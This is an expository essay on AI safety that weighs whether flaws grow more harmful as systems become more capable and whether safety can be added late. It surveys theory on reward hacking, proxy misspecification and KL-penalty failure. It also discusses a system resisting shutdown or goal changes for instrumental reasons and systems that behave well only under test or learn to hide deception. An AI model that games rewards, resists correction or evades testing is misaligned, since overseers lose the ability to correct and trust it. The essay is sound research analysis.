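# Safety of increasingly capable AI systems: why unintended behaviour grows more dangerous and whether safety can be retrofitted

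## The two claims and the terms they use

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Some of that harm comes from deliberate misuse, and some comes from unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that neither the developer nor the user wanted, as when an automated assistant deletes the wrong files.

Two claims about unintended behaviour recur in the field's literature. The capability claim is that a given flaw does more harm in a more capable system. The retrofit claim is that safety is hard to add to a general-purpose system that already exists. People often make both claims together because they support starting safety work early, since the work becomes more necessary and harder to do well over time. But either claim could be true without the other. A flaw might grow more dangerous with capability and still be easy to repair at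 any time, or late repairs might be extremely difficult in systems too weak for their flaws to matter much.

Each claim needs to be stated precisely enough that it could be proved false. Capability here means the difficulty and length of the tasks a system can complete, whatever their purpose. The capability claim is that if a flaw stays the same while capability rises, expected harm (the average over all occasions of use) also rises. The claim is false if expected harm stays level or falls. This is hard to test because a developer who releases a stronger model has usually trained some old faults out of it too, so comparing last year's model with this year's mixes the effects of two changes.

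For the retrofit claim, pick a level of safety and compare what it costs to reach from an early start and from a late one, counting money, time and lost usefulness. In its weak form the claim is that the late start costs more. In its strong form, the late starter cannot get there at any price. Equal costs would refute both. The level itself needs a measure, and Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use a handy one, "nines of reliability". A system that behaves acceptably with probability *p* has

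*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

nines, so 90% gives one nine and 99.99% gives four. Each further nine cuts the failures tenfold. If the retrofit claim is right, a developer who starts late pays more for the fourth nine than one who started early, or never gets it.

### How developers make a model, and when "late" begins

A general-purpose system is a single model that people use for many tasks its developers didn't list when they built it. Large language models are the most familiar example. Developers build these systems in stages.

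Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log *p*(next token | the tokens before it). This formula applies equally to good and bad advice, and to safe and reckless procedures, so the model learns to continue whatever the text contains.

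Post-training shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Developers may train it on examples of good answers so that it produces similar ones. They may also train it by reward, where the model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The scorer can be a person, another model trained on people's judgements, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Post-training usually adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set, so there is no separate safety part to inspect or replace.

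At deployment, developers add safeguards, which are protections separate from the model's own behaviour: filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who can use the model or which tools it can access, and monitoring of what it does. Developers can often add safeguards quickly because they don't have to change the model's parameters, but this also means the model keeps whatever tendencies it had.

A retrofit is a safety measure that comes after the part of the system it is meant to make safe. "Late" can therefore begin at more than one point:

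- **After pretraining.** The model already has most of its knowledge and skills, and the developer tries to steer their use. By this standard much of today's ordinary safety work is a retrofit. The early alternative would be to change what goes into pretraining itself.
- **After release.** Customers have built products around the model's habits, so a change that makes it safer may also break something. If the developer has published the parameters, copies are out of reach for good.
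- **After an accident.** The harm has happened, and the repair proceeds under pressure. The developer does now know at least one way in which the system fails, which nobody may have known before.

Applying evidence about one of these points to another requires an argument. For example, knowing that a repair after an accident was expensive does little to show whether post-training is a poor substitute for careful pretraining.

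### Three sources of unintended behaviour

Some unintended behaviour comes from a wrong proxy. A proxy is the measurable stand-in that a system is trained to maximise in place of what people want. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsalable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery did what it was programmed to do, but productivity was the wrong thing to maximise. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained model scores well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure.

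A system can also learn the wrong goal from good data. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagine a training set that correctly labels many observations of happy humans as good and many of needlessly suffering humans as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things mimicking happiness are good, and a system that learned this rule might build cheerful animatronic dolls. The data contained no examples of imitated happiness without the real thing, so the system could not learn the difference from them. Checking the labels would not reveal this problem, whereas the bottle factory's owner could have found his error by rereading his instructions. Soares and Fallenstein suggest a system that detects which distinctions its data leaves open and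 asks its operators about them, but they present this as an unsolved problem.

There are also honest mistakes, in which the system pursues the right goal but gets something wrong. For example, an assistant asked to delete last year's files might misread the date format and delete this year's instead. "Honest" here means only that the goal was right, and implies nothing about whether the system has an inner life.

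The three matter separately because capability affects them differently. A system that gets better at reading dates stops making the mistake about dates, while one that gets better at making bottles makes more bottles. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, drew the same contrast for a future human-level AI: it would have reason to improve its own machine vision, but if its preferences were mis-specified, it might never have an incentive to fix them. An honest mistake is often just a lack of capability, so raising the capability while keeping the flaw the same is close to a contradiction. The capability claim therefore applies mainly to wrong proxies and wrongly learned goals. The three can look identical from outside, however, and it may take a good deal of investigation to find out which one led to a deleted folder, for example.

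### Attempts, successes and severity

Expected harm has parts that can move in opposite directions, and it helps to write them out:

expected harm per task = (attempts per task) × (share of attempts that succeed) × (severity)

An attempt is any act that would do harm if it succeeded. It need not be intended to harm, so the assistant's deletion of the wrong files counts. Severity is the average harm a successful attempt does. The formula treats failed attempts as harmless, which is a simplification.

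In an invented example, a weak system attempts a harmful shortcut in 20 of every 1,000 tasks. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success does $500 of damage, for a total of $1,000 per 1,000 tasks. A stronger system makes the attempt in only 5 of every 1,000 tasks, but eight attempts in ten succeed and each success does $5,000 of damage, for a total of $20,000. The stronger system does twenty times the harm even though it misbehaves a quarter as often. To do only as much harm as the weak system, it would have to make the attempt in one of every 4,000 tasks, which is an eightieth of the weak system's rate.

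Real systems may not follow this pattern, but the arithmetic shows that a count of misbehaviour measures only one of the three factors, so harm can rise while the count falls. A drop in attempts is evidence against the capability claim if it happens because the stronger system can do the job properly and doesn't need the shortcut. If attempts drop because the developer trained the flaw away, the flaw has changed and the comparison no longer tests the claim.

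The division, which the AI developer Anthropic also applies to its own models, resembles one used in general risk analysis. Hendrycks and Mazeika give it as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where hazard covers both severity and prevalence and the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Their example is a chemical plant, whose operators can use less dangerous chemicals, build far from towns, or give workers protective clothing. They also divide the product by the ability to cope afterwards, which they say may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. Harm per task leaves out exposure. People give more tasks to systems that do them well, so total harm can rise even if harm per task stays the same.

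Severity also connects the two claims. If each failure does ten times the harm, a developer must make failures ten times rarer (one more nine of reliability) to keep expected harm the same. According to the retrofit claim, this improvement takes the most work for developers who started on safety late.

### Where the claims came from

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone begin their history of research on AI's gravest risks, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, with Alan Turing, but Wiener's article is the natural place to start for these two claims. Wiener discussed draughts programs that could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He drew from them an argument about speed that does not require the machine to be cleverer than anyone. A fast machine may finish its task long before people understand how it went about it, so their criticism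 comes too late to matter. An off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He concluded that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, and that where people cannot interrupt a machine, they should be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

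Wiener also gave a grimmer example than the bottle factory. If a machine learned to run a war by playing war games, and the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival. Both examples involve a wrong proxy, but the harm in the second is far more severe, and much of that difference comes from what people have connected the machine to. This complicates the capability claim, since capable systems may do more harm partly because people trust them with bigger jobs. Wiener's "too late" also means after the machine has started running, whereas the retrofit claim is about systems that have already been built. The factory owner could still stop the line and reprogram it if he noticed the problem in time.

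The idea that safety belongs in the original design is clearer in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, of MIRI. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out to describe the design features that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* brought his position to a much wider readership, drawing on his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In their account, designers should build friendliness in from the start, but should also expect their designs to have flaws and the system to keep learning, so they should provide checks and balances for a system that changes. Retellings often omit the second part of this position, the allowance for later correction.

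The urgency came largely from a scenario that *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, took from the statistician I. J. Good. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, then find further improvements, and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. If that happened, there might be no time to fix anything afterwards. A developer who trains and releases models in stages has more chances to intervene, so the retrofit claim needs other support to apply to ordinary development.

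In the research agenda that MIRI released on 23 December with *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein assumed that the first version of any advanced system would contain mistakes. They wrote that correcting an AI system of that time meant shutting it down and modifying its source code. But a smarter-than-human system might acquire new hardware or alter its own software, and almost any goal would give it a reason to resist having that goal changed. Designers would therefore have to build in a willingness to accept correction, which Soares and Fallenstein called corrigibility, before they needed it. Their description of correction doesn't fit large language models, whose behaviour depends on learned parameters and can't be fixed by rewriting a faulty line of code. Developers mostly correct these models by training them further.

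The revised agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), comes closer to the retrofit claim. In it, the same authors warn that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, and that people probably could not then align them with human interests. This is a forecast about machines far beyond any that existed, and the paper does not compare early and late costs. One objection is that engineers usually learn what safety a machine needs by working with it, so work done years ahead may solve the wrong problem. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but they thought that making no preparations was the larger risk.

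Hendrycks and Mazeika stated the retrofit claim explicitly in 2022, in a passage headed "Build In Safety Early", and did not rest it on superintelligence. They wrote that adding safety features late in the design process is sometimes infeasible, which leaves developers to deploy without them, and in milder cases costs more than adding them earlier. Their evidence comes from other technologies and includes an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. The passage cites no measurement on an AI model. They were much less sure of the capability claim and judged the overall effect of capability on safety to be mixed. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily but can also act destructively more easily, and a system that plans further ahead might take more care to avoid steps it cannot undo.

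## Why, in theory, capability makes a flaw more harmful

Hendrycks and Mazeika found the effect of capability mixed because they weighed many effects together. Theorists have got more definite answers by asking only what happens as a system gets better at maximising a proxy that leaves out something people value.

### Why an incomplete proxy first helps and then harms

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes, all of which a person values and wants more of. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot acts for the person, but its proxy objective counts only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually to raise its proxy score towards the highest value it can reach.

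Their theorem gives the conditions under which maximising an incomplete proxy must end badly. Let *U(s)* be the true value of a state of the world *s*, and let *C(s)* ≤ 0 mean that resources allow *s*. The first condition is that, for every level of value *u*, the set of states with *C(s)* ≤ 0 and *U(s)* ≥ *u* is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, the true value eventually falls below any given level as the robot maximises the proxy, whichever attributes the proxy omits and whatever method the robot uses. Compactness is also necessary, because without it a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while the true value keeps returning to a fixed level.

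For example, suppose the true value is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), *a* + *b* can be at most 10, and the proxy counts only *a*.

| *a* | *b* | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

At the start, four units of the resource are unused. The robot can add them to *a* without reducing *b*, which doubles the true value. After that, any further increase in *a* must be taken from *b*. Moving a small amount from *b* to *a* gains 1/*a* and loses 1/*b* per unit moved. The gain and loss are equal at (5, 5), but the loss is nine times the gain at (9, 1) and 999 times the gain at (9.99, 0.01). Once *a* passes about 9.47, the person is worse off than before the robot started. The proxy score does not show this harm, because it rises by the same amount for each unit added to *a*.

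The example fits the theorem exactly if we take ln(*a*) and ln(*b*) as the attributes, since ln(*b*) can fall without limit. If *b* could never drop below 1, the robot would end at (9, 1), which is worse than (5, 5) but still better than the start, so the person would gain even though the proxy is wrong. The harm an incomplete proxy can do therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall.

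Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation service. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the proxy because the others are hard to measure. Users' attention is finite, and as the system optimises the proxy, true value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

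The theorem describes the effect of optimising further and contains no variable for capability, so the claim about capability also needs the premise that a more capable system optimises further. That premise seems reasonable, since a weak system might stop at (5, 5) only because it cannot reach *b*. With it, the theorem implies that, as capability grows, a flawed proxy is useful up to a point and harmful beyond it. Experiments on language models have since found curves of roughly this shape. A good record with weaker systems is therefore poor evidence about stronger ones, because it may come entirely from the rising part of the curve.

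Real failures have mostly been milder than the theorem's limit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that large models usually fail by looking good to their evaluators without meeting the real objective, rather than by failing completely at the task. Long-winded answers and flattery are typical examples.

### Would a fuller proxy help?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that fixing a proxy's omissions by making it mention everything doesn't remove the difficulty. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. Such a proxy may score every possible outcome, but it carries only limited information about what its designer wants.

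They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot running an untrained network knows nothing about the world or about its designer's wishes, and it will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two cases. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

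bits of information about the designer's wishes ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the best chance a capable agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. *D* grows as the true value of pursuing an arbitrary objective shrinks towards zero. The 1/*p* appears because any one safe outcome the designer knows of may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs something like a contingency plan, with enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach at least one.

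How demanding the bound is depends on the numbers. With invented values of one in a million for *p*, 0.5 for the threshold and 0.01 for the value of an arbitrary objective, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues have far larger quantities in mind. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of them. But their theorem treats the values of different outcomes as unrelated, so learning one gives no information about another. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value but still treats separate groups as unrelated. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, and greater regularity reduces how much a designer has to specify.

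Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any information budget, however small, some proxy, combined with some degree of constraint on the agent, improves on the starting point. The constraint limits capability, which keeps the agent on the rising part of the curve.

### When staying close to a trusted model fails

Developers have a standard way of holding optimisation back. When they train a language model by reward, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a trusted model, typically the one they had before this stage of training. The training then maximises

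average reward − *β* × KL(new model ‖ trusted model)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the sum of *P(x)* log(*P(x)*/*Q(x)*) over all responses *x*, with *P* the new model's probabilities and *Q* the trusted model's. The hope is that the new model stays among the kinds of response on which the proxy is accurate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that limiting a model's KL divergence from the original model can fail to stop it from exploiting errors in a proxy reward, depending on how those errors are distributed. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that extremely high scores are rare but not negligible. With heavy-tailed error, for any reward target and any limit on KL divergence, however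 strict, some model meets both.

For example, suppose flaws in the scorer give each response from the trusted model a 1 in *t*³ chance of scoring above *t*. A new model copies the trusted one, except that one response in a thousand scores above 10,000. Its average reward rises by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the trusted model is only about 0.02. If instead one response in 100,000 scores above a million, the average reward rises just as much and the divergence drops to about 0.0003. If the chance of scoring above *t* were *e*^−*t*, which is a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, so making the bad responses rarer would not reduce it.

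Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic because training produces an enormous reward but no more true value than the trusted model. This is a weaker conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's unlimited loss. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the rare responses do, which the model leaves out. Kwa and colleagues also find that relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results as a comparison of tails. Optimisation remains useful while the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail becomes the heavier one.

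To see which kind of error real scorers have, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are models trained to grade responses. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text. A model that used their best string 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in average reward at a KL divergence of more than 13, a very small gain for so large a divergence. However, they could not search every string, and they think that independence fails in practice. The theorem also proves only that bad models exist, not that training would find them. A system that searches better would presumably be more likely to find them, though this inference is not part of the proof.

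This weakness comes partly from KL divergence itself, which increases very little when something rare becomes many times more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with Rényi divergence, which gives such changes far more weight. In the first scheme above, Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8, compared with 0.02 for KL, and it grows as the bad responses become rarer and more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty limits reward inflation for a broad family of heavy tails, and in their experiments it kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did. A developer could also cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a share-trading system would then have no incentive to make gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

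### Routes to harm that need no optimum

These results assume perfect maximisation, which no real system achieves, so a critic might dismiss them all as irrelevant to real systems. Capability can also increase harm in more ordinary ways that don't depend on this assumption.

One reason is that a capable system can take more actions. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) count the qualities that need checking when a system uses tools. Each tool adds at least one, such as whether the system used it correctly, and so does each pair of tools that interact, such as whether the output of one suited the other. With *T* tools, the count is at least *T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2, where *α* is the share of pairs that interact. If *α* is 0.4 and the developer can run two checks per tool, 10 tools give 28 qualities and 20 checks, which cover 71% of them. With 100 tools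 there are 2,080 qualities and 200 checks, and coverage falls to under 10%. As more tools are added, coverage approaches zero unless the number of checks grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang also prove that a system that responds to its evaluation puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses. Too little effort does not necessarily cause an accident, and one good check, such as whether the finished program runs, may cover many pairs at once. But the argument applies to any system that responds to incentives, as every trained system does to some degree.

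Capable systems also work for longer without anyone checking on them. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a job of 10 steps goes wrong about 1% of the time. If the chance of error per step falls to 0.01% but jobs grow to 1,000 steps, nearly 10% of jobs go wrong. An early error may also affect every later step before a person sees the result.

Wider use gives a model more occasions to fail, and because its copies share the same flaws, they can all fail at once. While a clerk's mistake stays in one office, a flaw in a model can cause the same error on the same day in every firm that uses it.

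The most disputed way capability could make a flaw more harmful is through instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* lists money, computing power and the goodwill of the programmers. For example, a sandwich-making system could use money to buy ingredients, and a story-writing system could use it to buy books to learn from. Continued operation helps too. In MIRI's example, a robot that walks over and makes a sandwich succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the rest of the time somebody may step in and switch it off. If the robot made interference less likely, it might succeed 99.9999% of the time. The second plan scores higher, so the robot needs no fear of death to prefer it. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the same reason why a system might resist changes to its goals, a risk that Soares and Fallenstein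 warned of.

By this argument, more capable systems will make more attempts as well as succeed more often, because an attempt that is likely to fail isn't worth making. The sandwich robot already gets its sandwich 99.9% of the time by behaving well. If a failed attempt to block the off switch always ends in a shutdown, the robot gains from trying only if it would succeed more often than that. If people would otherwise stop the system half the time, it needs only a better than even chance. The incentive is therefore greatest for capable systems whose aims their operators would oppose, and small for systems doing work their operators want.

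All of this reasoning depends on the system behaving as though it pursued outcomes over a long period and in varied circumstances. MIRI argues that this behaviour comes with the ability to do long, difficult tasks, because the system has to overcome repeated obstacles to complete them. On this view, the system would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle. But training could also teach a system which obstacles to respect, much as employees overcome obstacles at work without locking out their managers.

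### How the rate of bad attempts can fall while harm rises

These routes affect different factors of expected harm, and those factors multiply together. The earlier example of a system that misbehaves less but does more damage considered harm per task. The invented figures below also account for wider use, with harm in arbitrary units.

| | Tasks | Bad attempts | Attempts that succeed | Harm per success | Total harm |
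|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 1 million | 1% | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Newer system | 10 million | 0.1% | 20% | 5 | 10,000 |

The newer system makes bad attempts at a tenth of the rate, but total harm is a hundred times larger. Wider use alone multiplies the harm by ten. To keep total harm at 100, the developer would have had to cut the rate of bad attempts a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%.

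Kwa and colleagues describe a related trade-off in a toy model where a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how severe each hack is. If the system raises its average reward without moving further from the trusted model, the hacks become more severe while either their frequency or the quality of ordinary responses falls. Severity here means the size of the scoring error, not harm to anyone, so the parallel is loose. But the result gives a reason why training with a penalty for moving away from the trusted model might produce rare, extreme failures instead of common, mild ones.

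The table shows harm but not benefit. Ten times as many tasks may well bring ten times the benefit, and people could reasonably prefer the newer system despite the added harm. Not every factor can keep growing, either. The share of attempts that succeed can rise only fivefold more before it reaches 100%. After that, any further growth in harm has to come from greater severity, wider use or more attempts.

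### Objections, and the assumptions they deny

More capable systems understand people better, so it seems odd to imagine a brilliant machine ruining its owner through a misunderstanding. Melanie Mitchell, one of the sceptics whom Marklund and colleagues cite, gave a talk against what she called the "dumb superintelligence" myth. This objection denies that the proxy stays fixed while the system improves. A language model asked for a report interprets the request rather than following a formula, and if it then pursues that interpretation, better understanding improves the target itself. MIRI replies that a system can know what people want without pursuing it, and can pass an ethics test without having human values. In Wang and Huang's model, the whole disagreement is about one number, the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour in place of its developers' real aims. They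 hold that number constant as the number of tools grows. If it fell to zero, nothing would go wrong however many qualities went unchecked, but the model gives no reason to expect it to fall or to stay constant.

One objection is that more capable systems also make fewer mistakes, so bad attempts become too rare for the other factors to matter. The objection is a good one for honest mistakes, which capability tends to correct, but it is much weaker when a system pursues a wrong proxy, as in the bottle factory example.

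One objection to the theorems is that they assume optimisation continues towards its limit, whereas people can tell a system to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agree that an off switch removes the guarantee of disaster, but a switch is not much use by itself. They show that if the robot might do any amount of damage at any moment, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately and get nothing from it. The switch also has to keep working. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) classes off switches and corrigibility as alignment problems in their own right, since a system must value being stopped as its users do, or at least be indifferent to it. So the objection holds for systems that don't resist being stopped, and the argument from intermediate aims is about whether capable systems would resist.

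The objection that best fits ordinary practice is that developers revise their proxies, whereas the argument assumes a single fixed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, the person always puts the attributes that matter most at that moment into the proxy, and the robot doesn't change the world too much between revisions. In the earlier example, a person who revises at the right time stops rewarding *a* at (5, 5). If the robot moves one unit between checks and the person is one check late, they end up at (6, 4), where the true value is 3.18 and almost nothing has been lost. If it moves 4.99 units between checks, the same delay takes them to (9.99, 0.01). Faster systems and longer unattended jobs both make the second case more likely, so greater capability can still make a flaw more harmful unless people check often enough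 for the pace of the work.

Some methods depend less on timely revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must leave every omitted attribute as it found it. In the example, *b* then stays at 5 and the robot stops at (5, 5), which happens to be the best point available. They concede that this protection is hard to provide when there are many omitted attributes and nobody has written them down. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of plausible proxies at once, so that the system gains less by exploiting the quirks of any one of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once somebody has found it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to rule out beforehand. They leave open whether continual updating would avert catastrophe. They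 also leave open a question that matters at least as much for current products, whether their results apply to a model whose parameters stay frozen after training, since such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it.

Revision also requires somebody to notice that *b* matters. A developer who left *b* out because nobody could measure it will have the same trouble when adding it later.

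## Why, in theory, safety is hard to add later

Even a developer who notices that a proxy left something out still has to correct a system that already exists. There are six arguments that this is hard. Some imply only that the correction takes more effort the later it is made, which is the weak form of the retrofit claim, while others imply that it eventually becomes impossible.

### No separate part to repair

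If a bank wants an ordinary program to block withdrawals above a limit, a programmer can add a check to the lines of code that handle withdrawals. A trained network has no such lines. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives the example of the chess system AlphaZero. Anyone who looked inside it for an idea like "try not to lose my queen" would find mostly a vast set of numbers. According to this argument, developers can't attach a safety part to a network. They can only train it further, which also changes numbers that the rest of its behaviour depends on.

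Few people who work on these systems dispute that their inner workings are poorly understood. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, but researchers at leading AI companies flatly rejected this, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It). In 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the companies still did not know exactly why or how their models work.

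In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the conclusion. They point out that a developer can read and change every number in a network, whereas nobody can adjust a human brain connection by connection. Training uses this access to calculate which small change to each number would improve the score, and then makes all the changes at once. Belrose and Pope call this white-box optimisation. Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the numbers is a long way from understanding them. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because the method gives control even to someone who doesn't understand how the network works.

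Belrose and Pope add that developers can repeat an experiment as often as they like and reset the model's memory each time, which no psychologist can do with a person. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that a future system might keep learning during use, so it would no longer be the system developers had tested. Belrose replied that developers could also let the system learn during the experiments and observe the results.

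Pope is right that developers can change a network without understanding it, and they do so every day. But white-box optimisation improves whatever score the developer chooses. To make a system safer, the developer needs a score that reflects safe behaviour in the situations that matter. If the developer can't read the network, they also have to judge the result from the system's behaviour. The lack of a separate part is therefore mainly a problem if the tests are poor.

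### No list of uses to test against

The developer of a general-purpose AI system has no complete list of what people will use it for. Someone who adds safety to the system afterwards therefore cannot tell when the job is finished, because a customer may later use it for something nobody has tried. A lift is easier to check because its maker knows how people will use it, so an inspector can load it to its limit and see whether the brakes hold.

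A commenter on the essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod that meets the safety standard for a car part. Without the standard, the same rod would make the car exactly as safe, but fitting it would be unwise. Similarly, the missing list of uses leaves the developer without good grounds for trusting a model, even though it doesn't make the model any more dangerous.

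Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, accept that a model has no fixed context and conclude that developers have been looking for safety in the wrong place. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The text may look like an ordinary urgent message from a company, and the model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link. The only way to make the model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses work on the links themselves, so the defence belongs there. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to test models mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and want outside parties to lead that testing, since a developer has little reason to look for dangers it can't fix.

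They say that their essay is mostly about misuse and that its argument applies less strongly to accidents, but some of it still applies. Deleting files without asking is harmless in a folder of temporary files and disastrous in a hospital's records, and the model may lack the information to tell which it is working in. The hospital knows where the model is working and has a nearly closed list of uses for it, so it can withhold permission to delete, keep backups and require a person's approval.

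If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it is often normal for safety work to come late, because the setting in which a system is used doesn't exist until someone deploys it. But their approach leaves the work to every hospital and bank that uses the model, and they concede that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society. *AI safety is not a model property* also makes exceptions for content that is harmful in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to it, argues that some measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. A wrongly learned goal seems like a good thing to address in the model, since the model takes it into every deployment. A hospital may have prepared for an assistant that makes clumsy mistakes but not for one that works around its restrictions.

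### Tests reach only the situations somebody tried

When developers correct a model, they change its behaviour on the examples they have. Its behaviour elsewhere depends on the rule it learned from them. Suppose a system must either act or hold back in each of 100 kinds of situation, and the developer has checked 80 of them. Just over a million (2²⁰) ways of behaving in the other 20 would fit every check. That number exaggerates the difficulty, because most of these ways are irregular and networks tend to learn regular patterns, so training would be unlikely to produce them. But several regular patterns may fit the same checks, as in the example of the animatronic dolls.

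*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives examples of unintended behaviour. A programmer evolved small programs to sort images, and within about an hour they did suspiciously well. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the programs were sorting them by how long they took to arrive. In another case, a simulated robot trained with human feedback to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

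The example closest to a retrofit comes from Charles Ofria, who was evolving simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from replicating faster. He tested every mutant in an isolated environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first, then started to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop replicating there. They were far too simple to intend deception. They evolved this behaviour because Ofria had selected for slow replication only during tests.

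A more capable system might also learn to hide behaviour that training was meant to remove. Karnofsky imagines that developers notice deceptive behaviour, change the training, and then see fewer incidents. The system may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving them, or better at predicting when they would catch it. He points out that the last of these could be useful if developers audited real work often enough for the system to expect detection. Only experiments can show how often correction removes a tendency rather than hiding it.

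This argument doesn't show that the untested behaviour is bad. In each of Korzekwa's examples, somebody eventually found the flaw, and a developer who keeps looking in new places will find more. The argument matters most where a first failure would be too harmful to learn from.

### The time for correction may run out

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a capable system with a wrong goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed. If so, the system is easiest to correct while it is too weak to resist or hide, and a developer who waits until it is strong may lose the chance.

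Karnofsky compares AI developers to King Lear, who judged his daughters while he still held the throne and learned what they were like only after he had given it up. A system might behave well in every test because people could still switch it off. Giving it a real opportunity to take control would show how it behaves when they can't, but nobody can safely run that test. Volkswagen's engines turned on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide in real driving. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this partly by testing cars on the road, which, unlike the AI test, posed no great risk.

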